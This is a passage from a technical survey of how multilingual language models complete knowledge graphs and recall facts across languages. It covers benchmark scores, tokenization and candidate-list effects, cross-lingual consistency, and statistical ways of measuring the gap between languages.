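The order of the languages reverses with other methods. The table gives Hits@1 on DBP-5L for models that use names, the graph or both. The scores come from the papers by Hou, Chen and Chakrabarti, from *Joint Multilingual Knowledge Graph Completion and Alignment* (Tong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), which presents JMAC, and from Mbengue, who lists the scores of several recent models.

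| Model | What it learns from | Greek | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | names | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| mBERT | names | 9.2 | 15.2 |
| TransE | one graph | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| KG-BERT | one graph, with names | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| ComplEx | one graph | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| KEnS | five graphs | 27.5 | 14.4 |
| JMAC | five graphs, with names | 55.2 | 29.5 |
| AlignKGC | five graphs, with names | 57.6 | 37.2 |
| DMGNNSI | five graphs, with names | 63.6 | 38.7 |

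Japanese shows the same reversal, with mBERT's lowest score of the five languages (4.6) and TransE's highest (21.1). A few graph methods are exceptions, such as HolE, which scores 4.2 in Greek and 12.3 in English. KG-BERT judges whole facts written out as text, so it also works from names, yet it does better in Greek. Working from names therefore doesn't by itself explain why Hou's encoders favour English.

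Part of the Greek lead comes from using the other languages' graphs. KEnS, Chen and colleagues' system, trains a model on each of five languages' graphs and combines their predictions by weighted vote. For the question about Nintendo's industry, the English model's top predictions were television, publishing and information technology, while the Japanese model predicted video games, anime and consumer electronics. The other four languages have 81 percent of the voting weight on Greek questions and 57 percent on English ones. Voting doubled TransE's score in Greek, from 13.1 to 26.4, and raised it from 7.3 to 11.7 in English.

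AlignKGC, which Chakrabarti and colleagues built, merges the five graphs into one. Entities that are known to be the same, 30 percent of the matched pairs, become a single node. The system then compares the sets of subject-object pairs that two relations connect, and pulls the relations' vectors together if the sets overlap strongly. Finally, it pulls together the vectors of entities with similar names. Merging the graphs changes little by itself, and even lowers the English score slightly. The later steps raise both scores, the Greek one more:

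| Hits@1 | Greek | English |
|---|---|---|
| One graph alone | 23.6 | 18.8 |
| Five graphs merged | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| With matching of relations | 32.7 | 20.8 |
| With names | 57.6 | 37.2 |

The last row is weak evidence of how well mBERT handles Greek, because Chakrabarti and colleagues machine-translated the names into English before mBERT encoded them, and they had also trained mBERT on pairs of matching entities.

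They also report separate scores for facts that the training data contains in another language. AlignKGC gets 86.7 percent of these right in Greek and 87.8 percent in English, compared with 52.6 and 34.9 percent of the other facts. These scores imply that about 15 percent of the Greek test facts, but only 4 percent of the English ones, appeared in another language's training data. If the English share were also 15 percent, the English score would be about 43 percent instead of 37.2.

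The Greek candidate list is also shorter, with 5,231 entities against 13,996 for English. If AlignKGC ranks only entities in the language being tested, its English score with a list as short as the Greek one would be between 43 and 50 percent, estimated the same way as for Volapük. If the two effects add up, they account for between half and nearly all of the 20-point lead.

Tong and colleagues' experiments also indicate that borrowing across languages matters. When they removed the part of JMAC that matches entities between languages, its score fell from 55.2 to 35.3 in Greek and from 29.5 to 23.5 in English, so Greek's lead over English shrank from 26 points to 12.

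Comparisons between French and Spanish need more care because some papers have swapped the two. Tong and colleagues give French 12,382 entities, the number Chen and colleagues give for Spanish. Chakrabarti and colleagues copied KEnS's French and Spanish scores into the wrong columns. Readers can tell the graphs apart by entity count.

### XLM-R trained to write the answer

Song and colleagues instead write the subject and relation into a fixed template and train XLM-R base to produce the object's name piece by piece, with a filter that allows only names from a fixed list. They also train the model's vectors to follow TransE's rule that subject plus relation should equal object. Their data comes from seven non-English editions of DBpedia.

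| Language | Entities in training | Training facts | Test facts | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 27,765 | 24,193 | 731 | 30.9 |
| Turkish | 29,120 | 24,013 | 496 | 25.2 |
| Japanese | 68,279 | 50,164 | 789 | 22.1 |
| Finnish | 36,892 | 28,040 | 511 | 20.7 |
| French | 106,955 | 83,940 | 1,559 | 18.3 |
| German | 39,842 | 27,014 | 342 | 17.5 |
| Italian | 86,988 | 66,904 | 1,461 | 15.0 |

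The two languages with the fewest training facts have the highest scores. They also have the fewest entities, so the model probably had fewer names to choose from. These scores therefore can't show that a small graph is an advantage. The German score is based on only 342 questions and has a standard error of about two points.

These graphs have fewer than one training fact per entity, while DBP-5L has nearly six per entity in English and about 2.6 in Greek. On these sparse graphs, RotatE, a stronger relative of TransE, averages 8.2 percent over the seven languages, and the XLM-R system averages 21.4. Languages with few knowledge-base entries normally have sparse graphs, so this is fairly good evidence that an encoder trained on the task helps there. TransE's average Hits@1 is only 0.02 percent, but its Hits@10 of 19.1 is higher than RotatE's 17.3, so which of the two looks better depends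 on the measure reported.

### Languages the benchmarks leave out

The other standard benchmark, E-PKG, holds facts about products sold online. It covers German, English, Spanish, French, Italian and Japanese, with 21 relations. The Japanese graph is the smallest, with 2,642 entities against 16,544 in English. Japanese is among the languages with the most training text, so a low score on its graph reflects trouble with a small graph rather than a lack of training text.

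The languages in the other tests, DBP-5L, E-PKG and Song's data, also all have a great deal of text in XLM-R's corpus. The Greek test, which this field usually uses to represent low-resource languages, also favours entities that editors in other countries have written about, because Chen and colleagues built every graph outward from entities found in all five languages. A Greek village politician with no entry in the other languages is unlikely to appear.

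The languages with little text in Hou's extension are mainly Asturian, Esperanto and Volapük. All three use the Latin script, and Esperanto and Volapük are invented languages with many words from European ones. Their scores are close to or above the English ones, so they do not support the claim that completion is worst where text is scarce. The claim could still hold for a language like Lao, which has little text and its own script.

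Mbengue plans to test several of the recent models on DBP-5L, varying which languages they borrow from according to graph size, relatedness or the quality of the matched entities. The plan is then to repeat the experiments on languages with little coverage in knowledge graphs and produce new datasets for them.

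## Measuring recall of facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences

A tester can also turn the triple {France, capital, Paris} into a sentence with a gap, "The capital of France is ___", and have the encoder fill it. Encoders are trained by filling gaps in text, so the test works on a released model without further training on facts. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a type of knowledge-base completion.

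The tester writes one template for each relation, such as "The capital of X is Y", then replaces X with the subject and Y with one or more mask tokens for the model to fill in. An answer counts as correct if it matches the object in the knowledge base. LAMA, an English benchmark from 2019, works this way, and two groups extended it to other languages at about the same time.

### X-FACTR and mLAMA

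In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) covered 23 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Marathi and Malagasy. They wrote the templates by hand and added grammar rules. For example, the Russian template for "X was born in Y" has masculine, feminine and neuter verb forms, and a program puts the name of the place in the right case. Native speakers of five languages checked a sample and judged between 82 and 98 percent of the sentences correct.

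Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) covered 53 languages in *Multilingual LAMA* (mLAMA) by translating the templates with Google Translate and taking the names from Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph. They dropped any language with names for less than about a fifth of the facts, which left Afrikaans as the only language from sub-Saharan Africa.

The table shows P@1 on both benchmarks. The mLAMA scores come from *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024), which gave the model the right number of mask markers for each answer, while Jiang and colleagues had the model choose the number.

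| Language | mLAMA, mBERT | mLAMA, XLM-R large | X-FACTR, mBERT | X-FACTR, XLM-R base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19.1 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 8.2 |
| Turkish | 14.1 | 13.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| French | 12.7 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| Afrikaans | 12.1 | 8.2 | not included | not included |
| Vietnamese | 10.9 | 11.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| Korean | 6.7 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Russian | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
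| Japanese | 1.3 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Thai | 0.5 | 2.8 | not included | not included |
| Swahili | not included | not included | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Tagalog | not included | not included | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Models recall facts best in English in nearly every comparison, but scores in other languages don't consistently rise with the amount of text available. mBERT does better in Afrikaans, Swahili and Tagalog than in Russian or Japanese.

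The same encoder scores seven times as high in Turkish on mLAMA as on X-FACTR. One likely reason is that mLAMA leaves Turkish case endings outside the gap, so in "Bern 'da" ("in Bern") the answer is plain "Bern". X-FACTR requires the inflected form where the sentence calls for one. Knowing the length of the answer in advance also helps.

XLM-R's low scores may be a poor measure of its quality. *Enhancing Multilingual Language Model with Massive Multilingual Knowledge Triples* (2021) suggests that mBERT leads on X-FACTR because it has a smaller vocabulary and was trained on Wikipedia. The facts in both benchmarks also come largely from Wikipedia, so mBERT was trained on the source of much of what they test.

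### Answers of one token

The original LAMA test used only answers that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. This lets the model fill each gap with one prediction, but the same rule removes different questions in different languages. For example, mBERT's vocabulary has "France" as one token, but it splits Chinese text into single characters, so the Chinese name 法国 takes two. A one-token test would therefore drop a question whose answer is France in Chinese but keep it in English.

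In X-FACTR, 18,903 of the 45,684 English facts have a one-token answer, compared with 210 of the 23,142 Chinese ones. The one-token Chinese answers are probably things like chemical elements, which have one-character names, and brands written in Latin letters. Spelling also affects the number of tokens in languages that share a script. "Hamburg" is in mBERT's vocabulary, but the French "Hambourg" is split into "Ham" and "bourg".

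The effect on a reported gap can be drastic. Zhao and colleagues compared Italian and Japanese on mLAMA:

| | Italian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, all answers | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| mBERT, one-token answers | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Number of one-token answers, mBERT | 1,675 | 126 |
| XLM-R large, all answers | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| XLM-R large, one-token answers | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Number of one-token answers, XLM-R large | 923 | 244 |

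The gap of almost 16 points disappears when the test is limited to one-token answers. That result rests on 126 Japanese items, so it is weak evidence that mBERT has learned as many facts in Japanese as in Italian. The full test doesn't show that mBERT has learned almost no facts in Japanese either, because much of the difficulty lies in producing long answers. Across the 53 languages, P@1 falls as the average number of tokens per answer rises, with a correlation of −0.81 for mBERT and −0.74 for XLM-R.

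Zhou and colleagues' finding that XLM-R does almost as well in Turkish as in English also comes from a one-token test, so it covers only Turkish names that are single tokens in XLM-R's vocabulary.

### Filling several gaps at once

Encoders are not designed to generate phrases from left to right, so Jiang and colleagues tried several methods for predicting multi-token answers. The simplest predicts all the missing tokens independently. Others predict one token at a time, either from left to right or starting with the most confident prediction, and then revise their predictions. Each method runs with one missing token, then two, and so on up to a limit, and the final answer is chosen by the model's confidence.

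Better methods helped with long answers but hurt short ones. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ___", the simple method gave "Spanish", while the best method for long answers gave "his own words". In English the gains and losses roughly cancel out, but Chinese benefits more because almost all its answers are long. One method that revises its predictions raised mBERT's score from 13.6 to 13.7 percent in English and from 2.5 to 6.8 percent in Chinese, which narrowed the gap from 11 points to 7 without changing the model. Giving the model the correct number of tokens in the answer raised accuracy by 75 percent on average across languages.

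The rule for accepting an answer has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues also scored answers leniently, accepting any that contained the right tokens, even with extra ones around them. This raised mBERT's score from 19.1 to 22.6 percent in English and from 12.7 to 20.2 percent in French, cutting the gap from 6.4 points to 2.4. French may have gained so much because its nouns often need an article.

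### A typed list or the whole vocabulary

A model that can answer with any token often gives the wrong kind of answer. Jiang and colleagues sorted mBERT's mistakes by type and found that more than a fifth of the English ones repeated the subject, as in "Malin Reuterwall plays with the Reuterwall team". Kassner and colleagues found that mBERT filled "X was born in ___" with years where English BERT gave cities. A year and a city are both reasonable ways to finish that sentence, so a year that is scored as wrong doesn't show that the model lacks the fact.

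Kassner and colleagues therefore rank a fixed list of candidates, made up of all the objects that occur with the relation. They call this typed querying. The score of a name $e$ with $l$ tokens is the average log probability of its tokens in a sentence with $l$ gaps:

$$\mathrm{score}(e) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p(m_i = e_i),$$

where $m_i$ is the $i$-th gap and $e_i$ the $i$-th token of the name. For answers of more than one token, the mean P@1 over the 53 languages was 0.17 with typed lists and 0.03 with the whole vocabulary.

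Averaging token log probabilities favors names with a predictable second half. Suppose one candidate is a single token with a probability of 0.10, and another has two tokens with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.90. The two-token name ranks higher, with an average log probability of −1.55 against −2.30, although the product of its probabilities is only 0.045. When Jiang and colleagues averaged this way over the whole vocabulary, mBERT's English score dropped from 13.7 to 8.6 percent.

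A typed list of candidates makes the test closer to multiple choice, so its scores estimate whether the model can pick out a fact rather than produce one. The length of the list also matters, as with Volapük in the completion test, because a language with few translated names may have fewer candidates.

### Sentences with the wrong grammar

mLAMA translates each template once and then inserts names, so many of its sentences are ungrammatical. In the Russian version, the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya gets a masculine verb. The translations also contain wrong words. In the examples that Kassner and colleagues print, the Finnish and Malay sentences about capital cities use the word for capital in the financial sense ("pääoma" and "modal").

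It is not clear how much this lowers encoders' scores. When Kassner and colleagues had native speakers correct the templates, mBERT's score with the whole vocabulary rose only from 18.1 to 19.4 percent in German and from 5.4 to 6.2 percent in Hindi, and it stayed at 0.4 percent in Japanese. They also compared their machine-translated templates with the hand-written ones from X-FACTR on 14 shared languages, using typed lists, and the machine-translated ones scored one point higher.

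A later experiment found a larger effect. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, filled in the English sentence first and then translated all of it, so that the verb and the names agree. They tested Llama 2 7B, a generative model, on 15 relations with up to 50 wrong candidates for each question:

| P@1, Llama 2 7B | Russian | Czech | Ukrainian | Croatian |
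|---|---|---|---|---|
| mLAMA's templates | 51.2 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 70.7 |
| Whole sentences, Google Translate | 58.6 | 67.0 | 52.5 | 70.4 |

Correcting a template can't make its verb agree with every subject, which might be why the earlier corrections did so little. But the two experiments also used different kinds of model, so the gain for mBERT or XLM-R could be smaller. Each language has a different set of facts, so the high Croatian scores don't show that Llama recalls facts better in Croatian. Semenov and Sennrich avoid comparing languages for that reason. Kassner and colleagues divide each language's score by mBERT's English score on the same facts. By this measure, 21 languages reach at least 60 percent of the English level and 32 do not.

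Final punctuation can change the measured gap between languages. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, tested mBERT with and without it. Removing it raised accuracy in Chinese from 22 to 27 percent and lowered accuracy in English from 37 to 35 percent, narrowing the gap from 15 points to 8.

### Answers that follow the language of the question

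Kassner and colleagues asked mBERT where various works and products were created, using the same facts in four languages. The most frequent answer was Japan in English (170 times), Germany in German (217), Italy in Italian (167) and the Netherlands in Dutch (172). For other relations, the most frequent answer varies less between languages. For "X is developed by Y", it was Microsoft in all four.

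This bias means that the choice of facts can raise or lower a language's score. If a third of the questions about origin concern Italian products, a model that always answers "Italy" when queried in Italian gets a third of them right without knowing anything about the products.

It also suggests that the model's errors differ between languages, so combining its answers might cancel out some errors. Kassner and colleagues asked each question in all the available languages and took the majority answer. Pooling raised mBERT's score from 35.0 percent in English alone to 41.1, above English-only BERT's 38.5. On a harder subset that excludes facts easy to guess from the name, it rose from 25.7 to 32.1. The pooled score is a better estimate of what mBERT has stored across all its languages, but it doesn't describe what a person asking in one language would get.

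Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in the correct answers. Of the facts that mBERT recalled, it recalled half in only one language and only 3 percent in more than five. In most of that 3 percent, the subject's name contained the answer. Even English and Dutch had only 34 percent of their correct answers in common. For the developer of Tencent QQ, a Chinese messaging program, mBERT predicted "QQ" in English but correctly predicted Tencent in Chinese.

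### Consistency and accuracy

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. It can be high when accuracy is low, and vice versa. The table shows results for two invented models that each answer 100 questions in English and Thai.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in English | 30 | 30 |
| Correct in Thai | 3 | 30 |
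| Correct in both | 2 | 5 |
| Same answer in both, right or wrong | 62 | 10 |

Model A has a large accuracy gap between English and Thai but usually gives the same answer in both, because it makes the same mistakes. Model B has no accuracy gap, but its English and Thai answers rarely match.

Fierro and Søgaard found a real case like model A when they measured consistency within a language by asking the same question in different words. mBERT was as consistent in Japanese (0.55) as in English (0.54), but its accuracy was 0.13 in Japanese and 0.37 in English. In Japanese it often predicted the same frequent token however the question was worded. When they counted only answers that were both consistent and correct, the score was 0.09 in Japanese and 0.30 in English.

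*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which tests language models on judging claims, deals with this by measuring what share of the claims a model gets right in English it also gets right in the other language. For model A that is 2 of 30, or 7 percent, and for model B 5 of 30, or 17 percent. This measure leaves out facts the model gets right only in the other language, such as the maker of Tencent QQ.

Other measures compare whole lists of answers. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) introduced RankC, along with a version of the benchmarks that has the same questions and candidates in every language (about 3,000 questions in 53 languages). If $O_j$ is the share of the first $j$ answers that two lists have in common, RankC for one question is

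$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,O_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{-k}}.$$

RankC gives the most weight to the top of the list. Suppose the English list is Paris, Lyon, Nice and the Thai list is Lyon, Paris, Nice. The overlaps for the top one, two and three entries are 0, 1 and 1, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. RankC is therefore 0.33, although both lists contain the same three cities.

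Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, used RankC on three sizes of XLM-R and several generative models. They kept mLAMA's sentences in English and replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages, as in "باريس is the capital of ___". They compared each model's top five answers with its top five for the all-English sentence, whether or not the answers were right. As a control, they hid the subject to see how much agreement the rest of the sentence produces by itself.

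Differences in script lowered the consistency of XLM-R and Llama 3 more than differences in language family or region did. Encoder-decoder models were less sensitive to all three. Increasing XLM-R's vocabulary from 250,002 to 901,629 pieces, in the variant XLM-V, made it slightly more consistent, including in languages unlike English. Ai and colleagues conclude that a shared script helps but isn't necessary. Their finding about script is fairly convincing because their design isolates the recognition of names. It is weaker evidence about questions asked entirely in Arabic, because the rest of each test sentence is always in English.

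*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found that four newer generative models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, also give different answers in different languages. In *PolyFact* (2026), von Rad, Arts and colleagues trained two generative models on facts in 12 languages. Ordinary training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training set, but a method designed to improve consistency made answers agree more across languages.

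## Turning per-language scores into a measure of the gap

Every test described so far produces one score per language. Most papers reduce these scores to one or two numbers before judging the size of the gap. The choice of summary can reverse the conclusion, as XLM-R's scores on XL-BEL show.

Liu and colleagues tested the base and large versions of XLM-R as released and after training on the names in UMLS. This training moves the vectors of names for the same concept closer together, whatever their languages, and moves the vectors of other names apart. The table shows the number of names from each language and the P@1 of the trained models.

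| Language | Names in UMLS | XLM-R base, trained | XLM-R large, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10,277,246 | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| Spanish | 1,575,109 | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| Japanese | 329,333 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Russian | 291,554 | 35.4 | 41.9 |
| German | 231,098 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Korean | 145,865 | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| Chinese | 80,602 | 18.8 | 23.5 |
| Turkish | 51,328 | 42.8 | 46.1 |
| Finnish | 24,767 | 18.6 | 25.2 |
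| Thai | 0 | 20.6 | 28.7 |

The next table applies the common summaries to the scores before and after training. The last three rows cover all ten languages, including English.

| | Base, released | Base, trained | Large, released | Large, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 78.2 | 73.0 | 78.3 |
| Mean of the other nine | 0.1 | 29.5 | 5.5 | 34.7 |
| Difference from English | 0.9 | 48.7 | 67.5 | 43.6 |
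| Ratio to English | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Best minus worst language | 1.0 | 61.5 | 72.3 | 56.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 18.9 | 21.1 | 17.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.24 |

### Difference and ratio

After training, the base model's difference from English grew from 0.9 to 48.7 points, while its ratio to English rose from 0.13 to 0.38. A paper could therefore report that the gap grew more than fiftyfold or that it narrowed, depending on the measure. Every language gained at least 16.7 points.

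The difference was small at first only because of a floor effect. Zhou and colleagues' calibrated version of the same model scored 75.4 in English and an average of 9.8 in the other languages, a difference of 65.6 points. Compared with that difference, the one after training on UMLS names was about 17 points smaller. The large model had no floor effect in English, and training narrowed its difference from 67.5 to 43.6 points, as English gained 5 points and the other languages gained 29 on average.

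A ratio avoids some of this trouble but depends on whether one counts correct answers or errors. As released, the base model missed 99.0 percent of the English items and 99.9 percent of the others, which is almost the same rate. After training, it missed 21.8 percent in English and 70.5 percent elsewhere, more than three times the rate. The gap therefore widened as a ratio of errors but narrowed as a ratio of correct answers. A ratio is also unstable when the English score is tiny, and the base model's ratio of 0.13 for correct answers rests on ten correct English answers.

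Both measures compare each language with English, so anything unusual about the English test affects every gap. In XL-BEL, for example, the candidate names are mostly English, which widens every gap measured there.

### Averages and measures of spread

The mean score across the non-English languages shows whether they improved, which a difference between scores can conceal. This mean depends heavily on the choice of languages. Without Spanish, the trained base model's mean falls from 29.5 to 26.1. Readers should also check whether a reported average includes English. Liu and colleagues report an "avg" for this model of 29.5 in one table, where it excludes English, and 34.3 in another, where it includes English.

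Some papers measure the gap as the score in the best language minus the score in the worst. This range tends to grow as a benchmark adds languages, because each new one can set a new minimum. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, found that even the best model had a gap of over five points with only five languages besides English. With all 31, GPT-4o's gap was almost 50 points. The only models with small gaps had low scores in every language.

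The range also depends on the test, so each gap describes one model on one test. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) measured the range over English, Spanish and French. For Aya-expanse-32B, which is marketed as multilingual, it averaged 5.9 points on ordinary benchmarks and was 25.9 points on an instruction-following test.

The standard deviation uses all the languages, but it has the same floor problem as the difference, since it rose from 0.3 to 18.9 for the base model. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which fell from 1.31 to 0.55. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) refines this measure. It divides a model's score for each language and task by the estimated score of a typical model, then takes the coefficient of variation of the results. This adjusts for hard tests but hides any weakness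 that all the models share. If every model does badly in Thai, the expected score for Thai is low, and a model that reaches it appears to have no weakness there.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2L^2\bar{x}},$$

where $x_i$ is the score in language $i$, $L$ the number of languages and $\bar{x}$ their mean score. It is 0 when all languages score the same and approaches 1 when a single language has all the correct answers. The trained base model's 0.29 means that two languages drawn at random, with repeats allowed, differ by an average of 20 points, which is 58 percent of the mean score.

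Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, proposed the Gini coefficient for comparing languages because the standard deviation and the range depend on the scale of the scores and are sensitive to outliers. Two of the six properties they list are that the coefficient falls when a weak language gains what a strong one loses, and that it stays the same when every score doubles.

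The last property is also the Gini coefficient's main weakness, because the coefficient ignores the level of the scores. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) compared seven generative models on benchmarks in up to 63 languages. On the tests of understanding, Sarvam-30B and Aya-Expanse-32B had nearly the same Gini coefficient (0.110 and 0.112), but their mean scores were 35 and 56 percent. Even the model with the lowest coefficient, 0.064, had a range equal to 36 percent of its mean. One remedy is Sen's welfare index, the mean multiplied by $1-G$. On XL-BEL it rises from 0.1 to 24.4 for the base model and from 3.6 to 29.9 for the large one. Because the index rewards both higher scores and smaller gaps, readers still need to see the mean and the Gini coefficient separately.

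Languages with no test data can dominate the Gini coefficient. *GlobalBench* (2023), a leaderboard that tracks progress across the world's languages, gives a language with no dataset a score of zero. If $k$ of $n$ languages have equal scores and the rest have zero, the coefficient is $1-k/n$. Khanuja and colleagues calculated it over 23 languages spoken in India, but their question-answering test covered four of them and their inference test three. Even if a model scored equally well in every tested language, the coefficient would be 0.83 for question answering and 0.87 for inference. Khanuja and colleagues reported 0.83 and between 0.87 and 0.88, with hardly any change from model to model, and concluded that no model had reduced the disparity. Their coefficient mostly reflected missing test sets, so it could hardly have detected a reduction.

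### A regression on resources

None of these summaries takes account of how much data a language has. A regression can estimate how far scores fall as resources shrink, with script held constant:

$$P_l = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} R_l + \beta_2 S_l + \varepsilon_l.$$

Here $P_l$ is the score in language $l$, $R_l$ is the amount of one stated resource, $S_l$ is 1 for a language in the Latin script and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_l$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. Because the equation uses the logarithm of $R_l$, $\beta_1$ is the gain from ten times as much of the resource.

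For the trained base model, the relevant resource is the number of UMLS names. A least-squares fit to the nine languages with UMLS names gives a gain of 19.6 points for every tenfold increase in names (95 percent interval 10 to 29) and 16.5 points for the Latin script (2 to 31). Both intervals are wide. Without English, which has by far the most names and the highest score, the gain from names drops to 16.5 points (1 to 32). Turkish scores 13 points higher than the fit predicts and German 10 points lower, so the number of names and the script leave a good deal of the variation unexplained.

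Thai is missing from the fit because zero has no logarithm. Adding one to every count, a common fix, places Thai more than four units to the left of Finnish on the logarithmic scale and cuts the estimated gain from names from 19.6 points to 4.0. Testers should analyse languages with none of the resource separately. *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?* (Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal, 2024) studied topic classification in about 190 languages and separated those in mBERT's training data from those outside it. For languages in the training data, their share of that data best separated high scores from low ones. For the rest, the best predictor was whether they were Indo-European.

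The definition of the script variable also matters. In the fit above, it indicates whether a language uses the script of most candidate names. *Match the Script, Adapt if Multilingual* (2022) instead used whether a language shares a script with any of the encoder's training languages, and found this to be the strongest predictor of transfer to unseen languages.

Languages with more of one resource tend to have more of the others, so a resource's regression coefficient can change sign when another resource is added. Wu and Dredze regressed mBERT's F1 scores in named-entity recognition on the logarithm of Wikipedia size and found that each doubling was associated with a gain of 0.015. When they added the number of labelled training examples, the coefficient for Wikipedia size became −0.014. The labelled examples came from Wikipedia, so the two counts overlap and the regression can't separate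 their effects well. The negative coefficient is unlikely to mean that a larger Wikipedia harms the model.

Such results are fragile when they come from few languages. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a regression with one value for each of 31 languages, in which a non-Latin script explained 17 percent of the variance and the share of training data explained 8 percent. The effect of script was no longer significant when the regression included a variable for three languages written without spaces between words. The effect of training data became significant when the regression excluded those languages.

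The correlation between XLM-R's scores and Wikipedia size also varies by task, from 0.14 to 0.79 in *XTREME* (2020).

Uppadhyay and colleagues use a larger design, modeling each score as the sum of effects for the language, the model and the benchmark. On tests of understanding, languages typically differed from the average by 7.8 points. Adding resource class, script, family and distance from English cut this to 3.5 points, so these features explain about 79 percent of the variance between languages. However, the separate effect of resource class was small and its interval included zero, because script and family account for much of the same variation. These regressions describe how scores vary with resources, but identifying which resource is responsible requires experiments.

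### How much of a gap is noise

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of test items. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ items right, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of $p$.

| P@1 | Margin with 100 items | Margin with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| 30% | ±9.0 points | ±2.8 points |
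| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| 80% | ±7.8 points | ±2.5 points |

The formula breaks down near zero. XLM-R base got none of the 1,000 Thai items right, which would give a margin of zero. The Wilson interval works better there:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96.$$

It gives 0 to 0.4 percent for Thai and 0.5 to 1.8 percent for the model's ten correct answers in English.

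The uncertainty of a gap depends on whether both languages were tested on the same items. XL-BEL drew a separate sample for each language, so the variances of the two scores add. The trained base model scores 35.4 in Russian and 31.8 in German. This 3.6-point difference has a standard error of 2.1 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 7.7, so the test can't show which language the model handles better. When both scores are near 30 percent, a five-point margin of error on the difference requires about 650 items per language.

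If both languages have the same items, only the items with different outcomes matter. Let $b$ be the number right only in the first language and $c$ the number right only in the second. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the Russian and German tests had been translations of each other, with 74 items right only in Russian and 38 only in German. The difference would still be 3.6 points, but its standard error would be 1.1, and the confidence interval would run from 1.5 to 5.7. Results for one encoder before and after training are also paired if the test stays the same, so testers should publish the result for each item along with the totals.

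For the trained base model, the average over the nine languages is 48.7 points below English, with a margin of about 2.7 points from the choice of items. That margin applies only to these nine languages. If they stand in for a larger group, the spread between them also matters, and the margin on their mean of 29.5 is about ten points. Even that figure is rough, because Liu and colleagues chose the languages for variety rather than at random.

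Scores can also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the order of the examples and similar choices. Liu and colleagues used the same seed in all their experiments. Their trained XLM-R base averages 29.5 outside English and their trained mBERT 27.8, but nobody can tell from one run of each whether that order would hold with other seeds. Testers should train each model several times with different seeds and report the mean and standard deviation across runs.

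Low-resource languages often have the smallest tests and the least stable scores. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, trained small generative models and tested successive checkpoints (copies saved during training). On a physical-reasoning test with 100 items per language, scores changed from one checkpoint to the next by up to 16 points in Igbo, 10 in Yoruba and 6 in Amharic. Scores on German benchmarks changed by about one point.

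All the checkpoints were tested on the same 100 Igbo questions, so a 16-point swing means that at least 16 answers changed. The models were probably close to guessing on many of the questions. At the last checkpoint, four versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored between 69 and 72 in Igbo, which is far too close to rank them. Picking the best checkpoint for each language would also favour languages with noisy scores, and could make the gap between German and Igbo look smaller than it is.

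To check that gaps are more than noise, Uppadhyay and colleagues tested whether different models rank the languages in the same order. They used Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across their benchmarks, and agreement was greater than expected by chance on every one. This is good evidence against random noise, but models would also agree if the test in one language were harder than in the others.

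### When scores are comparable across languages

Scores of 57 in one language and 21 in another show a gap in the model only if the two tests are equally hard. For entity tasks, this requires parallel items, candidate sets of the same size, and a similar mix of common and rare entities.

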